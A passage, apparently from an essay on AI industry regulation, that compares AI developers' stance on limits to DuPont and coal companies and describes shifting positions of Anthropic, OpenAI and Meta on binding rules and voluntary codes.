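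Developers are also less likely to reverse their position as DuPont did, because they have no substitute to sell. A developer that accepts a limit on its most capable models is left with only its weaker ones, which may be why the companies talk about slowing down but seldom about stopping. But slowing down would not destroy the product, so developers have less to fear from it than coal companies had from the Kyoto Protocol.

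Neither reading fits every company. Anthropic now supports binding rules on its own product and has paid for a campaign supporting them, but it also drafted a weak bill. Within four years, OpenAI has supported outside control, then opposed it, then supported it again, while one of its executives helped pay for the campaign against state laws. Meta refused to sign the European code, and a year later signed an accord that it can leave without penalty.
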